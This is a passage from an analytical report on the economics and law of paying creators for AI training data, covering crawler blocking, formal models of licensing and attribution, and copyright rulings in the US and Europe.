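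Website owners objected to AI, not to crawling in general. Websites increasingly blocked OpenAI's crawler after the company announced it in summer 2023, while the share of pages blocking Google's search crawler stayed flat. Google's crawler brings websites readers, and they had little reason to expect the same from OpenAI's.

Blocking AI crawlers can reduce the release of data for training, but it doesn't reduce production, since the page still exists and people can still read it. The reduction in release is also uncertain. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites an experiment in which researchers put robots.txt files on their own servers and found that some kinds of crawler obeyed them more than others. A new robots.txt rule also doesn't remove text that a developer has already copied.

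Blocking also affects people the owner may not have meant to exclude. *Consent in Crisis* warned that a website that wants to stop commercial training often shuts out archives and academic researchers as well. *terms.txt* adds that more than a third of requests from identified crawlers come from multipurpose crawlers, so a rule against training can also make a website harder to find. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for millions of sites, has introduced a line for robots.txt that states separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. This would solve the problem if crawlers respected it.

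### What blocking did to newspapers

News publishers block AI crawlers far more often than other businesses do. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75% of 30 large newspaper websites had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with under 60% of the top 500 news sites and under 10% of top retailers. The newspapers acted at different times, mostly in the second half of 2023, so Zhao and Berman could compare those that had just blocked with those that had not yet blocked or never did.

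In the six weeks after a newspaper blocked AI crawlers, its weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to other newspapers. Three sources of traffic data gave similar figures. One was a panel that records the browsing of real households, so human visits probably fell too. Before the blocking, traffic at these newspapers had not been falling faster than at the others. No effect appeared when random blocking dates replaced the real ones.

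The result is still fragile. Only one of the three estimates clearly excludes zero, and the effect is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. News sites ranked between 101 and 500 showed no decline. Of the 30 newspapers, 24 eventually blocked at least one AI crawler, leaving only six that never did.

It is also unclear how blocking could have reduced readership so much so quickly, since chatbots sent publishers little traffic before May 2024. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned a newspaper less often after it blocked them, so fewer people thought of visiting it. But a model trained before the block would have kept whatever it had learned from the newspaper, so this explanation works only for systems that looked up pages live. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024, which suggests that they at least doubted the benefits.

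There is no sign that newspapers responded to AI by producing less. Zhao and Berman found that newspapers added interactive features and images to their pages after ChatGPT's release, but did not publish more text. Editorial jobs made up a growing share of their job advertisements, but newspapers could still have hired fewer reporters if the total number of advertisements fell. Zhao and Berman compared newspapers with other kinds of website or followed them over time, so their results do not show whether newspapers that blocked AI crawlers produced more or less than those that allowed them.

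### Does payment or an opt-out bring contributions back?

If contributors withdraw because of AI training, paying them or letting them opt out might bring them back. There is little direct evidence on this, and the best again comes from Unsplash. Photographers whose work was in the dataset were three times more likely than others to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which does not allow AI training on its images.

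Photographers in the dataset were three times more likely than others to join Unsplash+, which suggests that some of them were willing to publish on better terms. But Unsplash+ both pays photographers and protects their pictures from training, so the study cannot show which of the two attracted them. The number who joined may also be small. If 2% of the other photographers joined, for example, 6% of those in the dataset did, which would hardly make up for a 40% fall in uploads. Pictures on a subscription service are also available only to paying customers.

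The photographers had been giving their pictures away, so money alone cannot explain why they withdrew them. They were apparently happy for people to use their work for free but not for companies to train on it. Professionals reacted more strongly, which suggests that many of them feared competition. A payment large enough to make up for lost work might satisfy a photographer with that fear, but not one who objected to AI on principle.

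Shutterstock, which charges for its pictures, already shares its AI licence revenue with contributors. Its Contributor Fund divides a percentage of that revenue in proportion to how much each person supplied, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026). A photographer could therefore increase a payment by uploading near-duplicates, or pictures made with AI if the company failed to detect them. No study appears to have measured whether the fund increased the number of new photographs or persuaded contributors to stay. In the model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), payment keeps creators on a platform as suppliers of data while AI takes over their sales.

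Payment restores access in at least some negotiated deals. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found news outlets that blocked the popular AI crawlers but made an exception for a company they had a licence with. These publishers wanted payment for their articles and gave access only to the developer that paid.

A platform such as Unsplash could learn much more by randomly offering photographers payment for the use of their pictures in AI training, the right to opt out, both or neither. Comparing uploads across the groups would show whether contributors care more about money or control. Asking photographers how many pictures they had taken and kept back would help to distinguish changes in how many they take from changes in how many they share.

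### Which responses could a right change?

The photographers on Unsplash and the volunteers on Stack Overflow already had copyright in most of what they posted, but this did not prevent AI training because they had agreed to licences that let others reuse their work. A new exclusive right would help them only if they kept it when they accepted a website's terms, or if the website had to offer a separate choice about training. Otherwise, the website would probably ask for the new right along with the existing ones.

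An exclusive right would mainly affect publishers by making their robots.txt requests legally enforceable. The opt-out in Europe's text-and-data-mining exception already does this in part. AI developers would get less text, but everyone else might get more if publishers that could rely on the law stopped blocking archives or putting their pages behind a login.

A right to payment would have a different effect, because contributors could not refuse to let their work be used. A publisher that is holding out for money might release more, but a photographer who does not want their work to train AI at any price could prevent it only by no longer publishing.

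| Response | Could an exclusive right change it? | Could payment without a right to refuse change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographers upload less because they object to AI training | Probably, if the website's terms do not take the right away | Only if they mainly want money; otherwise it may drive them away |
| Publishers block crawlers to get a better price | Yes, for developers that agree to pay | Yes, if the rate is high enough that publishers do not hide their pages |
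| Publishers block crawlers because they fear losing readers to AI answers | It would strengthen the block, not remove it | Only if it makes up for the lost readers |
| Programmers ask a chatbot instead of a forum | No | No |
| Readers use a chatbot instead of Wikipedia and never become editors | No | No |

The last two rows need a small qualification, because an exclusive right could send people back to forums if it made chatbots much worse or much more expensive. Programmers would then post more questions, but only because they had lost a quicker way of getting an answer. AI developers could also pay experts to write new answers to programming questions, but this would not increase posting on the public forum.

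## What formal models say about paying for training data

An experiment on a platform such as Unsplash could show how photographers respond to payment. But having to pay also changes what developers and platforms buy and what they charge, and those reactions can matter as much as the payment. Economists study these reactions with formal models, in which each party anticipates what the others will do and makes the choice that earns it the most. A model can show which facts the answer depends on, though not how large an effect is in the real world.

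### A single buyer of creative work

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) compares free use of training data with a rule that makes an AI developer buy a licence from every creator. In the model, a single developer first offers each of many creators a price per unit of effort. The creators then decide how hard to work, and the developer combines their work into an AI whose revenue depends on its accuracy. Effort removes a creator's own errors, but not the errors that creators share because they follow the same conventions or hold the same prejudices.

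Free use does badly in this model because the developer pays nothing, so creators make no effort. The result is so extreme because the model assumes that creators have no other income, which is untrue of most authors and newspapers today. Dai and colleagues expect this assumption to become more realistic as people turn to AI instead of the original source. They also concede in a footnote that a developer with free access to existing work might still pay in advance for new work. Developers already do this when they commission data, so free use of existing work need not reduce the price of new work to zero.

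Licensing does better, but a lone buyer pays too little. Suppose a creator's errors are unrelated to anyone else's, each unit of effort adds $100 to the developer's revenue, and *h* units cost the creator 5*h*² dollars. Ten units would be best for society, because each further unit would cost more than the $100 it adds. But the developer would have to pay $100 per unit to get ten, and would keep nothing. It earns the most by offering $50 per unit, and the creator then supplies only five. The developer gains $250 and the creator $125, for a total of $375, compared with $500 for ten units.

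Creators whose work resembles other people's come closer to the ideal level of effort. Their work overlaps so much that even the ideal level is low, and the developer gains little by cutting effort further. In a large market of near-identical creators, each supplies about 79% of the ideal effort, compared with 50% for a wholly original creator. Dai and colleagues call the original creator's larger shortfall an "originality penalty". The term describes effort relative to the ideal, not earnings per unit of effort.

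In the example, strict licensing achieves three quarters of the possible gain and free use achieves none, so the model is a much stronger argument against free use than against licensing, although the paper describes both as "destined to fail". The shortfall under licensing depends on the developer having no competitors. If several developers wanted the same creator's effort, their bids would push the price above $50.

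In a second version of the model, which follows the market over time, a good AI can undermine its own supply of data. As the AI improves, conventional creators rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and the developer gains less from buying more of it. The developer pays everyone the same price because it cannot tell who is original, so original creators may leave when that price falls. If they do, the AI's accuracy has a ceiling, however much conventional work the developer buys. Shared errors would limit accuracy even if creators did not rely on AI, but their reliance lowers the ceiling. If every constant in the formula for the ceiling equals 1, it is about 0.62 with reliance on AI and 1 without it.

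Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would not leave if the developer could pay them more than other creators. Developers can do this in at least part of the market, since they pay lawyers and bankers far more than people who label images. The assumption of a single price is more plausible for bulk purchases of web text.

The proposed solution is an intermediary that bargains for all creators at once. It would pay creators the full value of each extra unit of effort and use fixed sums to divide the gains. In the example, the creator supplies ten units at a price of $100 each, but paying for them takes all of the developer's revenue. If the two sides agree to share the $500 gain equally, the intermediary charges the creator a $250 fee and refunds $250 to the developer. Each ends up with $250, which is as much as the developer earned when it set the price alone and twice what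 the creator earned then.

To set these sums, the intermediary would have to know how original each creator is, what effort costs and what each party could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues assume that it does, and present the scheme as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. The scheme also requires a way to verify effort. Their examples are automatic tests for code, scoring rubrics and experts' credentials, which suit commissioned data much better than novels.

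### Why payment can end a creator's sales

Luo and colleagues study a platform that sells creators' work alongside the output of an AI trained on it, as Shutterstock does. Their model has two creators, one better than the other. The platform first decides whether to add the AI and whether to pay for training. It then sets one price for both creators' work and another for the AI's output. The creators decide whether to stay, and then customers choose what to buy.

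Creators always receive a share of their own sales. If the platform pays for training data, creators can also choose to supply it, and those who do split the same percentage of the AI's revenue equally. If the platform does not pay, creators must accept training to stay on the platform. The most important assumption is that a creator who leaves takes her data with her, which makes the AI worse.

This example applies the paper's equations to two photographers and 1,000 customers, using the values behind one of the paper's illustrations. A photograph is worth $40 to a customer whose taste it fits exactly if the weaker photographer took it, and $70 if the stronger one did. It is worth less to customers with other tastes. The AI's images are of middling quality, but customers can tailor them, so they are worth $55 to everyone. Photographers receive 30% of sales, and staying on the platform costs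 the weaker one $516.

| | Without payment for training | With payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | $55 | $55 |
| Photographs sold by the weaker photographer | 49 | 0 |
| Photographs sold by the stronger photographer | 349 | 75 |
| AI images sold | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger photographer's income after costs | $2,800 | $8,100 |
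| Customers' gain (value minus price) | $6,200 | $300 |
| Platform's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Total surplus | $51,900 | $54,400 |

Without payment for training data, the platform would like to sell more AI images, because it keeps the whole $55 from each one but only 70% of the price of a photograph. It could shift customers to the AI by raising the price of photographs. But at $36 the weaker photographer would sell only 40 photographs and receive $432, less than her costs, so she would leave. Without her pictures to train on, the platform could earn at most about $8,600. It therefore keeps the price at $35.10, where she just breaks even.

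The payment gives the weaker photographer about $7,600 of the AI's revenue, so she stays even if she sells nothing. The platform no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the price of a photograph to $62.50, which is more than any customer will pay for her work. The AI then takes over most of the market, although it is no better or cheaper than before.

Both photographers gain from this. Total surplus rises by about 5%, because about 320 customers switch from photographs to tailored images, which most of them value more. About two thirds of the increase comes from former customers of the stronger photographer whose tastes her work did not fit well. But customers lose almost all their surplus, because the platform charges the full $55 that an AI image is worth to them. The platform loses too, so with these numbers it would pay only if the law required it. It might choose to pay if photographers'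 costs were higher, because it would then have to make photographs even cheaper to keep the photographers.

The same two photographers supply the same data in both cases, so payment does not increase the supply. It might if photographers could decide how many pictures to take, since the weaker one now earns $7,100 instead of nothing. Luo and colleagues leave the effect on new work as an open question.

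The protection that payment removes may also be weak in practice. The weaker photographer can threaten to leave only because she supplies half the training data. On a site with 100,000 photographers, one departure would barely affect the AI. She also loses her bargaining power if the platform is allowed to keep using her old pictures after she leaves. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this second point. It would apply to Unsplash, whose licences had already let others reuse photographers' work.

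Chaimanowong reaches a more hopeful result by letting creators choose between making an item by hand, at a cost, and having an AI produce a random one for free. If the platform does nothing, AI-made items oversupply some categories and leave others short. The platform cannot tell how an item was made, but it can pay extra based on the kind of item and how much of that kind the platform already has. These payments lead to more valuable handmade work and a higher profit for the platform. Creators in this model respond to payment by changing what they make, while the photographers in the other model decide only whether to stay and supply data.

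### Dividing money by contribution

In Luo and colleagues' model, two photographers split the AI's revenue equally, although one contributes more to its quality. If the platform divided the revenue by contribution, about $2,100 would move to that photographer from the other, who would still sell no photographs.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose a way to measure such contributions. Suppose an AI trained on four painters' work produces a new picture. Researchers train further versions of the AI on every combination of the painters, including none of them, and score each version by the logarithm of its likelihood of producing the same picture. Comparing the scores shows how much each painter's work adds.

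A painter's contribution depends on whose work the AI already has. A rule called the Shapley value accounts for this by averaging each supplier's contribution over every order in which the suppliers could have joined. Suppose supplier A's data alone would raise the score by 6, supplier B's alone by 4, and both together by 8. A adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 5. B adds 4 or 2, an average of 3. If a customer's payment leaves $8 for suppliers, A gets $5 and B gets $3.

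Wang and colleagues tested the method on the work of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the painter whose style a picture most resembled received the largest share. When a picture drew on none of them, the shares were nearly equal. The researchers welcome this because it favours nobody, but it also means that the four painters would split the money from such a picture. The shares always add up to 100%, so a separate rule has to set the total amount to be divided.

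The number of AI versions required also grows quickly, from 16 with four suppliers to over a million with 20. Shortcuts exist, including one that estimates contributions while the AI is training. Even so, Wang and colleagues expect their method to work best with a handful of large owners, because a very small owner's share would be tiny and unreliable. The method could divide money between four photo agencies, for example, but not between their photographers.

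Wang and colleagues also expect payment to keep owners supplying useful data, but their framework takes the datasets as given, so it does not test this. The Shapley value can overpay for new data. In the example, once A's data exists, B's adds only 2 points to the score, but B receives $3, and A's payment falls from $6 to $5. If each point is worth $1 and B's data costs $2.50 to make, B will make it even though it adds only $2 of value. Part of the reward for overlapping data comes from other suppliers, so it can lead people to produce more of what the AI already has. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by paying for effort at its marginal value and using a rule related to the Shapley value only to divide what is left over.

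### Getting paid twice for the same data

A supplier can also raise its Shapley payment without producing anything new. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses an example to show that the rule is unsuited to goods that anyone can copy. Two sellers have identical data, so each gets half the money. One of them then enters a second copy under another name. The rule now splits the money equally three ways, and the seller with two copies gets two thirds. With ten copies she would get ten elevenths, although the extra copies would not improve the buyer's results.

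*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a supplier's total Shapley payment rises with the number of copies it submits of its dataset. The theorem assumes that each dataset adds less value the more data the buyer already has, and that an exact copy adds nothing. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same pattern in an experiment where two parties supplied images of handwritten digits and one entered up to four copies of its set. That party's combined share grew with each copy, while the honest party's share shrank.

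The theorem also covers two rules that sellers cannot exploit by copying data. One, called leave-one-out, pays a seller for how much worse the AI would be without its data. In the example with two identical sellers, removing just one would not make the AI worse, so both would get nothing. A news agency could lose its entire payment because a competitor had reported the same facts.

The other rule, the Banzhaf value, averages a seller's contribution over every combination of the other sellers and counts each combination equally. If the data is worth $100, each of the two identical sellers gets $50. If one of them adds a copy, she gets $25 for each version, or $50 in total, so she gains nothing. However, her rival's payment falls to $25, so a malicious seller could still use copies to hurt a rival. The payments also add up to only $75, rather than the full $100.

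A payment scheme could ban exact copies, which are easy to find. Cropped photographs and reworded articles are harder to find, and they may add a little value, so they may deserve some payment.

### How a developer could reduce what it owes

The developer can manipulate the measurements too. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) studied two methods, TRAK and LoGra, that estimate contributions without retraining the AI on every combination of suppliers. Both use gradients, which describe how the AI's internal settings would have to change to make a given passage more likely. A training passage gets a high score if its gradient is similar to that of a new piece of AI text.

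The researchers trained a small AI on 20 popular public-domain books. In each test, they treated 15 of the books as written by authors who were owed money and the other five as free to the developer. At each of 1,000 points in the AI's output, an independent auditor scored every training passage and divided the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring passages. At first, the authors received 72 cents of every dollar. The rest was credited to the free books, and the developer did not have to pay it.

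The developer then trained the AI further on the authors' books and made it partly unlearn the free ones. The strongest version of this treatment cut the authors' share by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, even though the AI now relied on their books more. Keating and colleagues explain this by the size of the gradients, which reflect how much training on a passage would change the AI. A passage that the AI has learned well would change it little and so tends to score low, which leaves more of the credit to passages that it has half forgotten and that would change it more.

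In a separate demonstration, the researchers trained an AI on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. After similar treatment, it still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10 cents and Shakespeare's rose.

The paper's subtitle calls payment by attribution "incentive-incompatible", meaning that it gives developers a reason to undermine it. That claim is broader than the evidence, which comes from experiments and not a theorem. Keating and colleagues say they do not claim that every such scheme fails. Their AI model had about 11 million internal settings, far fewer than a commercial model, and they tested only two methods.

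The strongest treatment is also unlikely to be profitable for a developer. It reduced the AI's accuracy at predicting the next character in the authors' books from 68% to 48%, although another AI could more easily recognise which book the output resembled, which suggests that the style survived. Suppose a developer has $10 million in revenue and sets aside $1 million for suppliers, of which authors would normally receive $720,000. Cutting the authors' share by 62.5% would save $450,000, so the developer would profit only if the damage to the product reduced revenue by less than 4.5%. The mildest treatment, extra training on the authors' books alone, reduced their TRAK share by only 9.1% and still lowered accuracy to about 61%.

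The developer's motive depends on the payment rule as well as the measurement. In these experiments, the developer pays less in total when credit moves to a free book. If it had to pay authors a fixed total, shifting credit would only change how they divided the money. Suppliers would still have a reason to cheat, and not only by copying. Keating and colleagues cite research in which a supplier earns more by submitting examples that the AI predicts badly, so a scheme based on gradients could reward strange data over useful data.

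### Old work and new work

In *Generative AI and Copyright*, Yang and Zhang (2024) distinguish existing from future work in a two-period model. A regulator first sets the fee an AI company must pay for each item it trains on and the level of copyright protection for AI-made work. Creators then choose whether to work by hand, use the AI or produce nothing. In the second period, the company buys training data, improves its AI and sets a new price, and creators choose again. The most skilled creators work by hand, moderately skilled creators use the AI, and the least skilled produce nothing.

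When there is plenty of unused old data, free use is best for everyone, including creators, who benefit from a better AI tool. When old data is scarce, the AI can improve only if people keep producing new work by hand, and free use may discourage them so much that it slows AI development.

The reason is that the company buys at random from old and new items. Suppose it buys a million items at $10 each from a pool of 99 million old items and 1 million new ones. Each new item has a 1% chance of being sold, so the fee adds only 10 cents to what its creator can expect to earn. About $9.9 million of the company's $10 million goes to work that already exists. If only 1 million old items were left, the chance would rise to 50% and the expected fee to $5, which is much more likely to affect what people create.

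When data is scarce, the best fee also depends on how strongly AI-made work is protected. Strong protection makes the AI more attractive to creators, so fewer of them work by hand and the AI has less new material to learn from. A fee for using human work can counteract this. Yang and Zhang find that free use speeds up AI development when protection for AI-made work is weak and slows it when protection is strong. In their examples with scarce data, a government that cares mainly about AI progress should set a higher fee than one that cares mainly about consumers.

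Yang and Zhang suggest that video models still had plenty of unused data, while language models had used up most of theirs. But a shortage of old data does not by itself justify a fee on all training data. In their model, the AI company can train only on work that people make to sell to others. Real developers can also commission data, and then the whole payment goes to new work. The model also assumes that AI-made material cannot improve an AI. Yang and Zhang say that their main results hold as long as human work is more useful than AI-made material, but developers have less need to encourage human work as AI-made material becomes more useful.

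*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans 2024) models a developer that needs too many works to negotiate with their owners. The regulator first chooses the rules. Creators and the developer then invest in quality without knowing how much the AI will harm each creator's sales through what Gans calls leakage, which lets some of the AI's customers get a work without buying it. They set their prices after learning how much each work leaks.

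With full copyright, the developer cannot negotiate licences, so it trains without the works and the AI is worse. With no copyright, the developer trains on everything, but creators invest less because they expect some customers to get their work from the AI. In the simplest version of the model, they reduce quality in proportion, so if they expect a fifth of customers to get the work from the AI, they make the work a fifth worse. No copyright is the better rule when the works are valuable for training and the expected harm is small.

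Gans then proposes a compromise. The developer may train on everything, but a creator whose losses exceed a threshold can later claim the lost profit. If the threshold were $5,000, a publisher that lost $20,000 in profit could recover it, while one that lost $1,000 would get nothing. Creators invest more than they would without copyright because they can recover large losses, and the developer can still use all the data. Payment depends on the harm to the creator, not on how much the work contributed to the AI. Gans's scheme would therefore give more attention to what AI produces. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that there are arguments for doing so, though regulation has mostly concentrated on training.

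The loss is hard to prove. A textbook might sell fewer copies because a chatbot reproduces it or because a rival published a better one. The scheme also pays nothing for a work that is very useful for training but loses no sales. It therefore protects the existing incentive to create for readers without adding an incentive to create for AI.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gans distinguished between small and large AI models. For small models, which need few enough works that the developer can negotiate with their owners, copyright is better than no copyright. For large models, whether it is better depends on the harm and on the value of the works for training. The published version (2026) concentrates on large models.

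### Testing the assumptions

Many of the models' disagreements come down to facts that researchers could measure.

| Assumption | Why it matters | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Creators depend on money from training | With no other income, they stop working under free use in Dai and colleagues; in Yang and Zhang, sales to other customers keep some of them going | Creators' income by source, and their output before and after a fee begins |
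| One developer can set the price | It pays too little in Dai and colleagues; in Yang and Zhang, competition removes its profit | Prices for similar data with one bidder and with several |
| A creator who leaves takes her data with her | Her threat to leave protects her sales in Luo and colleagues | Licence terms after a creator leaves, and the quality of an AI retrained without her work |
| An AI needs new human work | Free use can slow AI development in Yang and Zhang | The quality of the same AI trained with and without recent work, or with AI-made substitutes |
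| AI replaces purchases of the original | Copyright has little to protect in Gans if it does not | Sales of works that a chatbot can reproduce, compared with similar works that it cannot |
| Contribution scores are reliable | Payments in Wang and colleagues depend on them | Scores in large models before and after researchers add copies or train the AI further |

AI developers could make some of these measurements privately, because they know what they pay and can retrain smaller models without particular data. Outsiders would need the contracts and the training data to do the same, but they could study lost sales by comparing how books or articles sold before and after a chatbot could reproduce them.

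Even with these measurements, we would still need to estimate how much new work a payment produces. Suppose a publisher produces 1,000 articles a year, and a developer's fee of $100 for every article it produces raises that to 1,025. The developer pays $102,500 and gets 25 articles that would not otherwise exist, at a cost of $4,100 each. If it could commission similar articles for $1,000 each, the fee would be a more expensive way to get more training data, although readers would also benefit from any extra articles the publisher released. If the fee instead raised production to 1,200 articles, each additional one would cost $600, which is less than commissioning it.

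## Proposals to license or pay for training data, judged by the evidence

The effect of a payment rule depends on what developers may already do for free, which is still uncertain as of December 2026. American courts have disagreed, and European law seems to allow training unless owners object, though the European Court of Justice has not yet confirmed this.

### American law after *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

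American law permits some copying without consent as fair use. A judge considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it serves a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative use, and less likely if it produces a substitute. Kupferschmid (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightholders' group, says in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* that most of the more than 100 American lawsuits against AI companies depend on fair use.

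In June 2025, one California judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its pirated library was not. Another ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use. Dai and colleagues point out that the second judge based his ruling on the evidence before him and said that better evidence from the authors who sued could have changed the result. He was most interested in "market dilution", the theory that AI-written books will flood the market and reduce authors' sales.

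The first ruling from an appeals court concerns a compilation. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each judicial opinion. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million opinions, which nobody owns. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos. Each paired a legal question with four to six passages, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

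The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute and left the rest for trial, according to the ABA Journal. The Third Circuit upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. It held that editors show enough creativity for copyright when they choose a point of law and decide how to express it, and that Ross's use was not fair because Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the court refused a rehearing on 2 December and that Ross, which closed in 2021, plans to take the case to the Supreme Court.

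Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that it threatens chatbot makers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express an idea. The court stressed that Ross's AI was not generative, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's system found existing passages and wrote nothing new. The developer of a general chatbot is probably safer than Ross was, but a developer that trains on Westlaw and sells the result to lawyers may not be.

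*Ross* also shows how a right can restrict the release of data. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters' arguments on appeal cited both an emerging market for AI training data and its own refusal to license Ross. Such a market is little use to a buyer if the data belongs to a competitor that will not sell. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the trial judge also counted lost licensing opportunities against Ross. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because developers will pay for such licences mainly if they think the law requires them to.

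But Ross could have built its product despite the refusal, because the opinions were free and lawyers could have written the questions from scratch. If that had taken an extra 15 minutes per memo at $60 an hour, it would have added $375,000 to Ross's costs. That sum would matter to a start-up, but if a single owner had controlled the opinions themselves, a company would have had no alternative source at any price.

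The largest pending dispute began when the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that publishers in the litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works and that a New York judge had not ruled on fair use by early November. If the court awarded the usual minimum of $750 for each work, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion. The federal government told the judge that training should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Sag and Gans, who have both written about the economics of licensing, also filed in support of fair use.

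The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If the judge agrees, publishers would lose much of their power to charge for training but could still charge for live access, which most new licensing deals already include.

### The European exceptions

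Europe's text-and-data-mining exceptions cover the database right as well as copyright, so they apply to both a collection and the works inside it. Owners can opt out of commercial copying but not of copying for scientific research. Developers may keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires.

LAION, a German non-profit, used the Common Crawl web archive to compile links and captions for 5.85 billion images, a dataset many developers have used to train image generators. A photographer sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check that its caption matched. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that the research exception allowed the download.

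The European Court of Justice has not decided whether the commercial exception covers the training of chatbots. One of its advisers, Szpunar (2026), considered the question on 3 November in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, though he thought it hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles. He regards training as copying but finds that it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably harm their owners, which suggests he would let the exception cover it. The Court need not follow him. A Munich court ruled in 2025 that the exception did not protect OpenAI when its models had memorised song lyrics.

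*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that in January 2026 members of the European Parliament supported a presumption against unpaid training, which developers would have to rebut by being open about their data. In March the full Parliament voted for what Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) calls a lasting solution, but only the European Commission can propose a law. The Commission held a consultation from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). It is considering "targeted modifications" of copyright law, according to Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026).

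The Commission wants creators to earn more and developers to get content more easily. These aims conflict if every use requires a separate deal. Four questions help compare the options. Does payment depend on somebody making something new? Does the rule make it more expensive to build datasets from other datasets? Do small contributors receive any of the money? Does the rule encourage owners to release data or withhold it?

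### Permission for every use

The strictest proposal would require developers to get consent before training on any protected work. A bill in the US Senate, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, would make developers liable for training without consent. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The White House, by contrast, described training as fair use in March 2026, asked Congress to leave that question to the courts, and suggested exploring voluntary licences.

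The economic argument for requiring permission is that clear ownership lets people bargain. If a work is worth more to the developer than its owner loses by licensing it, the two should be able to agree on a price. The developer would usually be paying for a work that already exists, though a reliable market could persuade some people to make more.

Bargaining works badly when a dataset has billions of items. If LAION had paid one cent for each image, the fees would have come to $58.5 million, and finding and contacting the owners would have cost far more. A commercial developer might be able to pay that, but a non-profit that gave its dataset away could not. Sag's doubts about licensing at this scale apply to small owners too, because one cent would not compensate a photographer for the time spent reading the contract.

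Jurcys and Fenwick think AI agents could solve part of this problem by negotiating access, credit and payment for creators and developers. Automated bargaining would reduce the cost of each deal, but it would not make an ordinary photograph more valuable to a developer that has millions like it, or lead a competitor such as Thomson Reuters to sell. Agents could also collude on prices, so Jurcys and Fenwick want public supervision.

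A right to refuse AI training might still bring back contributors such as the Unsplash photographers, who could then publish for human viewers only. That would increase the material available to the public while reducing what developers can use.

### An exception with an opt-out

Under Europe's commercial mining exception, a developer needs no agreement with the millions of owners who don't opt out. If the owners of 5% of the images in a collection the size of LAION's opted out, the compiler would lose about 290 million images but could keep more than 5.5 billion without negotiating.

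But the owners who opt out are probably not typical. The *Consent in Crisis* audit found far more restrictions on actively maintained websites than on the rest, so developers lose more of the text they value most. Owners who opt out can then ask for payment, which the others have given up, often without knowing it.

An opt-out is also hard to express. *Key Issues* (2026), by Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known free licences, says that there is no agreed standard and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a standard and a European registry of opt-outs. A registry would be especially useful if it identified works as well as websites, because a developer may find a photographer's picture on a fan's blog that lacks the opt-out notice on her own site.

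Jurcys and Fenwick cite critics who expect opt-outs to do little for individual owners but still burden developers. The British government favoured a similar exception but backtracked in March 2026 after an outcry from artists. In India, the software industry has supported an opt-out as a cheaper alternative to compulsory payment. The artists' opposition and the industry's support both make sense, since an opt-out leaves most data free and offers income mainly to owners who already have bargaining power.

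### Collective licensing

Collective schemes such as STIM's licence for Swedish music are voluntary, so they cover only the works of people who join. Nordic countries have long let a representative organisation license the works of non-members too, unless they object. Spain's culture ministry drafted a scheme of this kind for AI but withdrew it in early 2025 when creators opposed it.

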